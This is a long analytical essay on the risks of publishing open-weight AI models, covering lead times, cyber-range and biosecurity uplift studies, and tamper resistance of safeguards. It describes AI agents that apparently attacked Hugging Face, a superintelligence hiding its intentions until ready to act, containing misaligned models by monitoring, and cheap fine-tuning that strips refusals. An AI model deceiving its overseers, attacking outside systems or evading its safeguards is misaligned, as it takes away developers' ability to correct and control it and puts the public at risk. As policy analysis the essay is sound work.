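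Additional holders might add very little to the risk. If three companies each had an independent 90% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would is 99.9%. A thousand more holders could raise that by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The argument that open release is dangerous because it adds holders is therefore most persuasive to people who think the leading developers are fairly careful, a view MIRI does not hold.

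A hard-line opponent can answer that open release does harm earlier, while people could still stop short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next competitor would likely catch up within a couple of years. Openly released near-frontier weights would probably shorten these times, since any competitor with enough chips could start from them. On this reasoning, the main fault of open release is that it makes stopping harder. This argument is persuasive to people who think governments might stop AI development, but those who expect the closed companies to keep racing regardless have much less reason to care whether the companies also release their weights.

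### What a six-month lead is worth

Alexander agrees with MIRI that nobody currently knows how to align AI, but he does not conclude that open weights add much to the threat of a takeover. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open model, and he expects the gap to last. If the closed developers have not solved alignment, he writes, "it's not like the big companies have things under control", and their systems become dangerous first. If they have solved it, their aligned systems have six months to warn people, prepare for dangerous open models and work out a strategy. Even after that, he expects the defenders to have the advantage.

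Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, has made a bolder version of this reply. The February 2026 forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes him as suggesting that a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028. He thinks, though he is not confident, that by then "an army of superintelligences" would probably discover any terrorist group that used it to build a bioweapon. The post, which does not oppose open models in general, argues that this defence would need worldwide surveillance, which no country could impose alone or have ready in time, and that closed models are not far enough ahead to provide it.

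The measured gaps support the objection. In Kokotajlo's example, defenders have roughly a year, but Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months. On hacking, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Six months may also be less time than it sounds. About eight weeks passed between someone at OpenAI first seeing the agents' message board and the discovery that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Noticing a problem inside a single company therefore took nearly a third of the six-month lead. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes how AI systems that help to build their successors could speed up development until it outpaces risk assessment and the testing of protections. Six months would then represent a larger gap in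 capability, which would help defenders with closed models, but it would not give governments more time to pass a law or hospitals more time to replace vulnerable software.

A hard-liner can also use Alexander's own view of takeover against him. He is willing to wait for a first incident, but not with superintelligence, because he expects it would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to act. If a closed system could hide its intentions that well, its developer might think alignment was solved and spend the six months relying on a misaligned system's advice.

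Alexander's reply also omits an intermediate case, in which a developer contains a misaligned model without aligning it. The monitoring and stronger sandboxes that OpenAI introduced after July are meant to do this. Such a model might be tolerably safe inside one company, but publishing its weights could make it dangerous by putting it in the hands of 1,000 holders. Alexander could answer that developers would use their contained models to work on defence during the lead, but that would help only if people could rely on the work of a model whose goals they do not trust.

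## Proliferation, cyberattack and the defenders' reply

The proliferation argument is that a model can also do great harm by following the wrong person's instructions. New abilities usually appear first in closed models, which a few companies run and supervise. Some months later, an open model has the same abilities. Criminals, small states and individuals can then use them, and no company can see what they do or cut them off.

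A large state already employs skilled hackers, so a capable model would mostly save it labour, but a gang that could never recruit such people would gain a new capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argues that a government that can't control dangerous models will end up controlling people, with mass surveillance at best and authoritarian rule at worst. He thinks withholding the weights would leave everyone freer.

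Hacking is a good test of the argument, because government institutes have measured it in both open and closed models.

### What the network tests measure

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps on about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in each attempt.

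Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's attack simulations. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones by the summer, and the two most capable did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

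The range is easier than many real targets because nobody defends it, the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and AISI deliberately built in a route to the end. CAISI concludes that a model able to finish it can attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone has given it access, but this does not show that the model could attack a bank with a security team.

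AISI's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months is based on both this range and shorter tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking even when new.

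AISI gives the range less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. But the range may be more relevant to the proliferation argument, because an expert can plan an attack and use a model that is good at single tasks, while a novice needs a model that can carry out the whole attack.

### When open models should catch up

If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 set the standard in April 2026, a lag of four to seven months puts a comparable open model between August and November. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind.

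This inference assumes that open developers can reproduce a sudden jump as quickly as they have reproduced steadier progress. AISI says the two April models represent some of the largest jumps it has seen, and warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. The inference also assumes that developers want to release models with this ability. Moonshot reportedly removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts that assumption in doubt.

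AISI and CAISI jointly tested the previous version, Kimi K3, in July, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If one success is enough to count as matching Mythos Preview, an open model did so after about three months, sooner than the estimate implied.

By the other measures Kimi K3 was well behind. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that tests how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores to one decimal place:

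| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave full control (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, but didn't need to do so for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because it learned from the answers of Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If that is right, open models could lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in ordinary programming until their developers train them for hacking directly.

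Closed models have meanwhile solved a much harder range than The Last Ones. On 1 December, AISI announced that two of OpenAI's models had solved Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

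The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with comparable hacking skills during 2027. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who applies a lag of four to six months. Counted from AISI's announcement, that would mean April to June 2027, though GPT-6 Astra had already been in use for some time when the announcement was made. The forecast again assumes that open developers can reproduce a sudden gain in capability. Models went from no successes to success in every run within a few generations, so defenders may also get little warning from an open model's earlier failures.

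Zero Energy was still an artificial target with no human defenders, and a set-up error let the models start deeper inside the network than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a statement from Haigh that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own.

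AISI lists several barriers between such a test and a real attack. Developers monitor and restrict their models, and an attacker has to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its security team. An open model of the same ability would lack this monitoring, but its user would still have to get into the network and stay ahead of the defenders.

### The case for arming defenders

Microsoft's July letter calls for defenders to have models as good as the attackers'. Its signatories argue that open models let many more teams find flaws, simulate attacks and help with repairs. One team's repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it.

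There is some evidence for this. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder. Software makers also released patches at record rates in the months after June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But the best hacking models were closed then, so this is weak evidence about what would happen once anyone could download one.

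Earlier hacking tools are a partly encouraging precedent. Easy-to-use tools such as Metasploit caused alarm in the 2000s, according to a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. Attackers adopted them, but so did serious defenders, and hacking did not become effortless for everyone. The commentary also warns that automation often does most damage before defenders adapt.

Closed release can leave out important defenders, who could download an open model without negotiating for access. In April, Axios reported that only some US agencies had access to Mythos Preview. The National Security Agency had it, but CISA, the agency responsible for defending civilian government networks, did not.

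Still, defenders' need for good models doesn't by itself require publishing the weights. A company can give hospitals and software makers access to a closed model months before attackers have anything like it, which is why AISI regards the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. Publishing the weights extends access to everyone the company would have missed or turned away, including criminals and small security teams with no contacts at an AI company.

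The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. thezvi replies that this reasoning mostly doesn't apply to weights. A researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model can't remove it by correcting a line, the way a programmer can fix a mistake in public code. The comparison works better for software that defenders use the model to check than for the model itself.

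### Why attackers may gain more

Amodei used a pandemic virus to illustrate his doubt that broad access favours defenders, but that example doesn't settle whether it favours them in hacking. Anthropic's reply to the letter leaves such questions to tests before release. A test on a cyber range measures only what the model can do. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more also depends on how quickly thousands of organisations repair their systems, which no test of a model can measure.

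Martin reports a reason specific to hacking from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who says defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". A break-in either works or fails, and automated systems do well with such clear signals, but defence often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also work on systems that people are using. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a bad repair can shut down the business it was supposed to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

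His argument is stronger for the organisations that run software than for the companies that write it, because a software maker can test a repair before shipping it, and a failed test harms nobody. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, also says AI could strengthen systems and detect threats. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats. The NCSC is building automated defences for government networks, though he says nobody should rely on such defences yet.

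Better tools for finding flaws would also leave many weaknesses untouched, because software updates can't fix problems like exposed passwords. When AI models reached real systems during the summer's security tests, they mostly got in by basic means, such as exposed login details, according to Martin.

### How long repairs take

The usual answer to fears about open models is that society will build defences and adapt. MIRI replies that even where defences eventually succeed, they may lag behind attacks, and attackers can do damage in the meantime.

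How long that period lasts depends on three times. Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability and defenders immediately start using it to find and repair flaws. Let R be the time an organisation needs for its repairs, L the time until an open model has the same ability, and E the further time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw with it. The organisation is then vulnerable for

R − (L + E),

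or not at all if this is negative.

If L is six months, which is within AISI's estimate, and E is one month, a browser that updates itself within a month is safe throughout. A hospital that needs a year to replace its old software is vulnerable for five months, or for seven if L shrinks to four months. If L stayed at six months but closed models made a similar jump every six months, the hospital would eventually be vulnerable for five months out of every six, even though it completed every repair. MIRI's point therefore holds for the hospital but not for the browser.

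The formula assumes that defenders can use the closed model from the first day. An agency that waits three months for access starts its repairs three months late, so it stays vulnerable for up to three months longer.

The NCSC is trying to shorten R by telling organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they can't repair or monitor. Haigh admits none of the advice is new. If organisations have been slow to follow it for years, a model that is better at finding flaws may not speed them up much.

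Mowshowitz expects open models to reach Mythos Preview's level within about a year of July 2026. He sees three options: fix enough software flaws in time, accept the damage, or make the open models safe despite their capabilities. He considers the last impossible, so he expects a mixture of fixes and damage, and the same again with the next jump in capability.

By the same formula, the hospital would finish its repairs in time if the developer held back the open model's weights for five more months. A lag in defence against hacking is therefore a reason to delay publication for a limited time, which is less than hard-line opponents want. They can answer that some systems will never be repaired, however long the delay. But owners can disconnect such systems, and an organisation with good backups can usually recover from a hack. The case for never publishing therefore has to rest mainly on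 harms that are harder to undo.

### Who can afford an attack

The cost of computing power is a weak barrier to a single attack. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and its fastest about $50. These sums are small compared with the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time.

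A successful attack can cost much more than a single attempt, however. If a model costs $46 per attempt and succeeds once in ten, each success costs $460 on average. In a real network, some of the nine failures might also alert the defenders, which never happens on The Last Ones.

These prices are for hosted services, where the provider could notice an attack. Running one of the largest models privately requires renting or buying whole servers, and the cost would deter some individuals but few organised gangs or states.

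Computing power matters more for the number of attacks. At $460 per success, breaking into 1,000 networks as weak as The Last Ones would cost $460,000, which a large gang could pay but most individuals could not. The networks' owners could afford to test them, since each would pay only for its own. But an owner has to find and close every way in, while an attacker needs only one, and a small firm with no security staff has nobody to act on the test results.

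## Evidence on whether open models help make pandemic agents

A deliberately caused pandemic would be much harder to undo than a hack. Some viruses spread without further effort by whoever released them, so a single success could kill millions. Opponents of open release argue that open models make such an attack more likely, because few people have the expertise to make such a virus and a model that supplies it enlarges this group. Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove its refusals and use it unobserved.

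*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats pathogens as a different class of threat from conventional weapons because pathogens copy themselves, while the effects of conventional weapons stay local. Critics of the argument that open models help people make pandemic agents mostly accept this distinction, but they doubt that a lack of expertise is what stops people from making them, or that models add much to what the web already offers.

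### Why attack may outpace defence

In Anthropic's reply to the industry letter, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, to support his fear that biological defences would come years too late. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) similarly note in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread worldwide within weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. If infections hypothetically doubled every five days, one case would become about a million in 100 days.

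Software makers can repair flaws before attackers find them, but a vaccine maker would have to guess which virus an attacker will choose, then test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to whole populations. Holding back an open model for another six months might give a hospital time to replace its software, but would do little to get vaccines ready. Better ventilation and stocks of masks would help against many viruses, though putting these in place widely would also take years. If models do help attackers, the risk of biological attacks therefore supports much longer restrictions than the risk of hacking does.

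Gopal and colleagues judged in 2023 that an attacker would find hardly any viruses in the scientific literature that were likely to start a new pandemic if released, partly because people have some immunity to the descendants of historical strains. But they added that some research programmes were looking for such viruses and sharing their genome sequences.

### The 2023 experiment

Gopal and colleagues, including Esvelt, wanted to know whether publishing the weights of future models would help people cause mass death. They could not test future models, so they imitated them by having participants state their malicious intentions plainly enough to trigger even the weaker safeguards of 2023. They assumed that a well-safeguarded future model would refuse any openly malicious request.

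The 17 participants, all from the Boston area, ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and none did virology research. They spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The team chose this virus because people's immunity today makes it a poor weapon. Virologists and other specialists the team consulted thought it had about a 95% chance of failing to spread.

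Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight language model. "Base" was the model as Meta released it, and "Spicy" was a version that other developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to ignore its safety training. The team spent another $20 training Spicy on virology papers, which did not noticeably improve it.

Eleven of the 17 participants kept strictly to the instructions. The Base model refused almost all of their openly malicious requests, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to answer. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close, and several learned that it would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Spicy's answers also contained invented facts and citations, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. Members of the team could get all the key information from Spicy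 in under an hour, but they knew which answers to ignore.

Gopal and colleagues saw this as evidence for their claim that safeguards cannot make up for publishing the weights. Their experiment supports part of this claim well. Removing Llama 2's refusals was cheap, and the altered model answered questions that the original refused. But the experiment does not show whether the model helped anyone do something they could not otherwise have done, because no group worked using only the web.

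### The dispute over the missing comparison

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assessed several arguments about open models against a common checklist. It says the 2023 study identified a clear threat and briefly discussed what limits an attacker, but did not analyze how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a model or make a comparison with information on the internet. It also criticizes the study for not examining the risks of closed models, which users can sometimes trick into answering.

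Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, without claiming that it was unavailable elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks feasible. This is plausible, but the study lacked a web-only group, which would have shown how large the difference was.

One of the study's authors, speaking personally, later conceded much of the criticism in an online exchange. The author agreed that a control group with web search, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the results did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a capable model works as a cheap expert tutor and not merely as a search engine. The author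 suggested that anyone confident that models will not help bioterrorists should say whether they would also bet on models having almost no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years.

The bet is a good reply to someone who thinks models will never help, but it doesn't show how much they will help an amateur. Critics in the same exchange argued that the practical work is harder than the theory and that a tutor helps little with it. The author answered that many laboratory problems are the sort a student would take to a senior colleague, and that community laboratories have made equipment easier to access than people assume.

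Another critic pointed out that most useful laboratory questions sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. The experiment partly supports this objection, since one participant got help from Base by concealing the purpose of the questions. If innocent-sounding questions are enough, keeping the weights private removes only part of the danger. However, a company that sees all of a user's questions may still recognise a pattern that no single question reveals, and nobody can monitor a downloaded model in this way.

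### What models know, and what novices can do with it

Experts also disagreed about newer models. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that, as of late 2024, models did not meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons beyond existing sources of information. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey stated the opposite view in the title of their 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, which is cited in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

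Some of the best evidence for the more worried side came from test scores. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) lists several statements about practical laboratory work, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Expert virologists, who could look things up but not consult colleagues or models, averaged about 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities.

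Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, then studied what people without that expertise could do with such models. Ten participants with no scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the web. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer computer task each, with or without models. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

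Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the web alone and 27.7% with models, which is higher than the experts' average. This is much better evidence of uplift (the amount by which a model raises someone's chance of completing a task) than the 2023 experiment, which had no web-only group.

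The models did not help in one exercise, where participants with them scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. The team had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to find the right literature. If so, a model may add less for someone who already knows what to read. The team also made mistakes in presenting this exercise, so its result is less reliable than the others.

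The findings also suggest that the safeguards of closed models were weak. Participants used mainly closed models, and 89.6% of those with access showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This makes the difference between open and closed release in 2025 smaller, though a company can still strengthen the safeguards on a hosted model after release.

### The laboratory trial

That study took place entirely on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with the physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team randomly assigned 77 people to use the web plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google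 DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so using them was more like using an open model than it would be for an ordinary customer.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They calculate that a trial with results like these would detect a doubling of the odds of success from using models only about 36% of the time.

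Other measures favoured the models. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if models made no difference. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around this estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a mild hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

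How much a 1.4-fold increase matters depends on how likely an attack already was. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a pandemic, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The yearly chance of a pandemic is then about 1%, and models raise it to 1.4%. If the pandemic would kill ten million people, that adds 40,000 expected deaths a year. If each person's chance were instead one in 100 million, the same increase would add only 40. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, so people who agree on what the trial found can still disagree about the danger by a factor of a thousand.

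### Why tests and laboratories disagree

A test question supplies the right vocabulary and a list of possible answers, but a novice at a laboratory bench has to work out what has gone wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's advice makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that people without training often cannot do this. In one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and participants with models requested the correct ones no more often than those without. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that in computer-based tasks, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

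Hands-on skill is also hard to convey in text. In the laboratory trial, participants with and without access to models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over time, those with access found models less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that models would have helped.

Small errors also add up. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, a model has a 90% chance of giving correct advice on each, and any error ruins the result. A user who cannot spot errors then succeeds 35% of the time. At 98% accuracy, the success rate is 82%. Test scores could therefore rise for some time with little effect on laboratory success, which could then rise quickly. A user with some training might succeed with a less accurate model by catching its errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic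 university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

A trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about those of late 2026, because models have improved and people have had another year to learn how to use them. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models now make fewer mistakes of the kind that held participants back, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into a single project.

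If open models lag by four months in biology, as Epoch AI found they do in general, they caught up with the models used in the trial around the end of 2025. The trial is therefore a rough guide to open models that people have been able to download for about a year. It gives little reason to think those models turned many novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

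### Open models in late 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. On the text questions of a newer version of the virology test, GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Beam with 52% and Kimi K3 with 50.5%. Human experts scored 21.1%. On a related test about human pathogens, the 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The average model in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 41.1% on an earlier version of that test. Open models now appear to know more practical virology than the leading models of mid-2025 did, though the two versions may differ in difficulty.

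Most of the 13 models also had weak safeguards. Reflection AI gave them 398 requests that SecureBio thinks a model should not answer for the general public. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%, but none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. A malicious user of those ten would often not need to remove the safeguards first.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty participants without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but one Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

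The company's trial is too weak to support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with bioweapons. Like the 2023 experiment, it had no group working with the web alone, so it can only compare one open model with another. The groups were also very small. If one user in ten could obtain a good plan from a model, a group of ten would contain no such user 35% of the time. Most participants scored zero, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the danger comes from exceptional users and a published model may have a great many users. The Kimi user who scored 56 might have been exceptional, or might have done just as well with a search engine.

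Better evidence will be hard to get. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that governments and companies keep key findings about biological weapons confidential, and that rules often prohibit the tests that would settle the question. Reflection AI says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

### Threats that nobody has published

All these studies concern known viruses or routine laboratory skills. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) tested whether a model could reveal a danger that scientists had not yet made public. His test case was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A group of scientists had concluded that such bacteria could be catastrophic, and he ran the test shortly before the group published its report in December 2024.

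Esvelt gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web, and two used the web alone. Those with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and those without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 would have scored 36. When Esvelt, who knew the answer, questioned the model himself while trying not to reveal any of it, the model's summary scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 when questioned the same way.

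From this, Esvelt proposes four stages. In the first, a model cannot reason about the threat. In the second, it can do so for an expert who already knows the danger, in the third for an expert who does not, and in the fourth for someone with no training. Sonnet had reached the second stage, which Esvelt thinks could serve as an early warning, giving developers time to add safeguards before later models reach the third.

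Esvelt calls the experiment a case study because it involved one threat and very few people. He admits that he may have unintentionally given the model hints, and that a new model could skip a stage. The early warning would also be less useful for open models, because if experts recognise a danger only after a developer has published a model that can explain it, the developer can add safeguards to later models but not to the copies already in circulation.

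### What biosecurity researchers ask for

Gopal and colleagues wrote that preventing the spread of highly capable models' weights appeared to be "necessary – but not sufficient" to prevent mass harm, although they thought the models of 2023 had arguably not yet become too dangerous to share. They proposed liability rather than a ban. A developer that published its weights, or failed to keep them secure, would have to pay for any catastrophe above a set size to which the model contributed, regardless of who caused it. It would also have to carry insurance, priced according to the model's biological abilities.

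Critics said this would amount to a ban. If an insurer estimated a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would do $10 trillion in damage, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, which few developers could pay. Gopal and colleagues could answer that the public otherwise bears this cost without being asked. But an insurer has no good way to tell whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, so the premium would depend on the same uncertain risk that experts disagree about.

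Zhang and colleagues argue that before many people can use a model, open or closed, governments and developers should either show that it does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger protections. Amodei similarly demands mandatory tests, and he thinks even China might accept them for biological weapons, since preventing such weapons is in its own interest. If nobody can build lasting protections into a model's weights, such a rule would permanently bar the release of any open model that failed the test.

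Others would rather control the data. *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens* (Iraola Iribarren) reports on an open letter in which more than 100 researchers ask for limits on a small share of new biological data. They are mainly concerned about specialised models, distinct from chatbots, that learn from genetic sequences and can help design viruses. They propose five levels of protection, from everyday biological data that anyone may share to data on viruses altered to be more dangerous, which only vetted researchers could use. The developers of two such models, Evo and ESM3, have already left some viral sequences out of their training data.

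Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the letter, presents data controls as a promising response to widespread open-weight biological models. He assumes that models will be released openly, whereas Gopal and colleagues hoped to prevent this. Data controls share a weakness with controls on weights, because neither data nor weights can be recalled once they are public.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA would work whichever model a customer had used, because the company that makes the DNA can refuse a dangerous order. Esvelt also supports this approach, through SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that provides screening software. But companies screen inconsistently, as his co-author complained in the exchange over the 2023 study. Models may also learn to evade screening. Reflection AI found that Kimi K3 scored highest of the 13 open models in a test of that ability, with an average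 of 46.2%. The test was simulated and had only ten tasks, but the result suggests that companies will need to keep improving their screening as open models advance.

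## Whether safeguards can be built into published weights

Much of the biosecurity case against open release would no longer apply if developers could publish a model that lacked dangerous knowledge and that nobody could cheaply retrain to acquire it. The protections on a hosted model don't achieve this, because many of them are separate programs that screen the user's requests and the model's replies. A developer can publish these filters alongside the weights, and an honest business may want them, but anyone else can run the model without them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call these filters trivial to disable. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model once they have downloaded it. A lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights themselves, but an attacker can change those too.

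Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside the weights survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Researchers often measure it by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning the safeguard withstands, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. To build in a safeguard, developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, or keep that knowledge out of the training data.

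### Refusals and the gpt-oss test

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, as the forum explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* points out. Removing refusals takes little money or expertise, and most people don't need to do it themselves. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, Hugging Face offers thousands of models with refusals removed, and hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

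OpenAI had expected this and attacked gpt-oss itself before publishing it, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train an equally good model from scratch. Further training brought the refusal rate close to 0% without making the model worse at general tasks. The team then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

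On a test of long written answers about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Overall it was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. A model at that level gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The hacking training achieved little, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

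The refusals had already failed, so OpenAI relied on the model's limited capabilities when it judged gpt-oss safe enough to publish. This reasoning will stop working as models improve. Wallace and colleagues write that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues, and that safe releases will then probably require new methods.

Another developer's test has a similar limitation. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes tests of versions with and without refusals. In the cases examined, no version gave useful dual-use information, meaning information with both peaceful and harmful applications. The result is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show that a more knowledgeable one would be safe.

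### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

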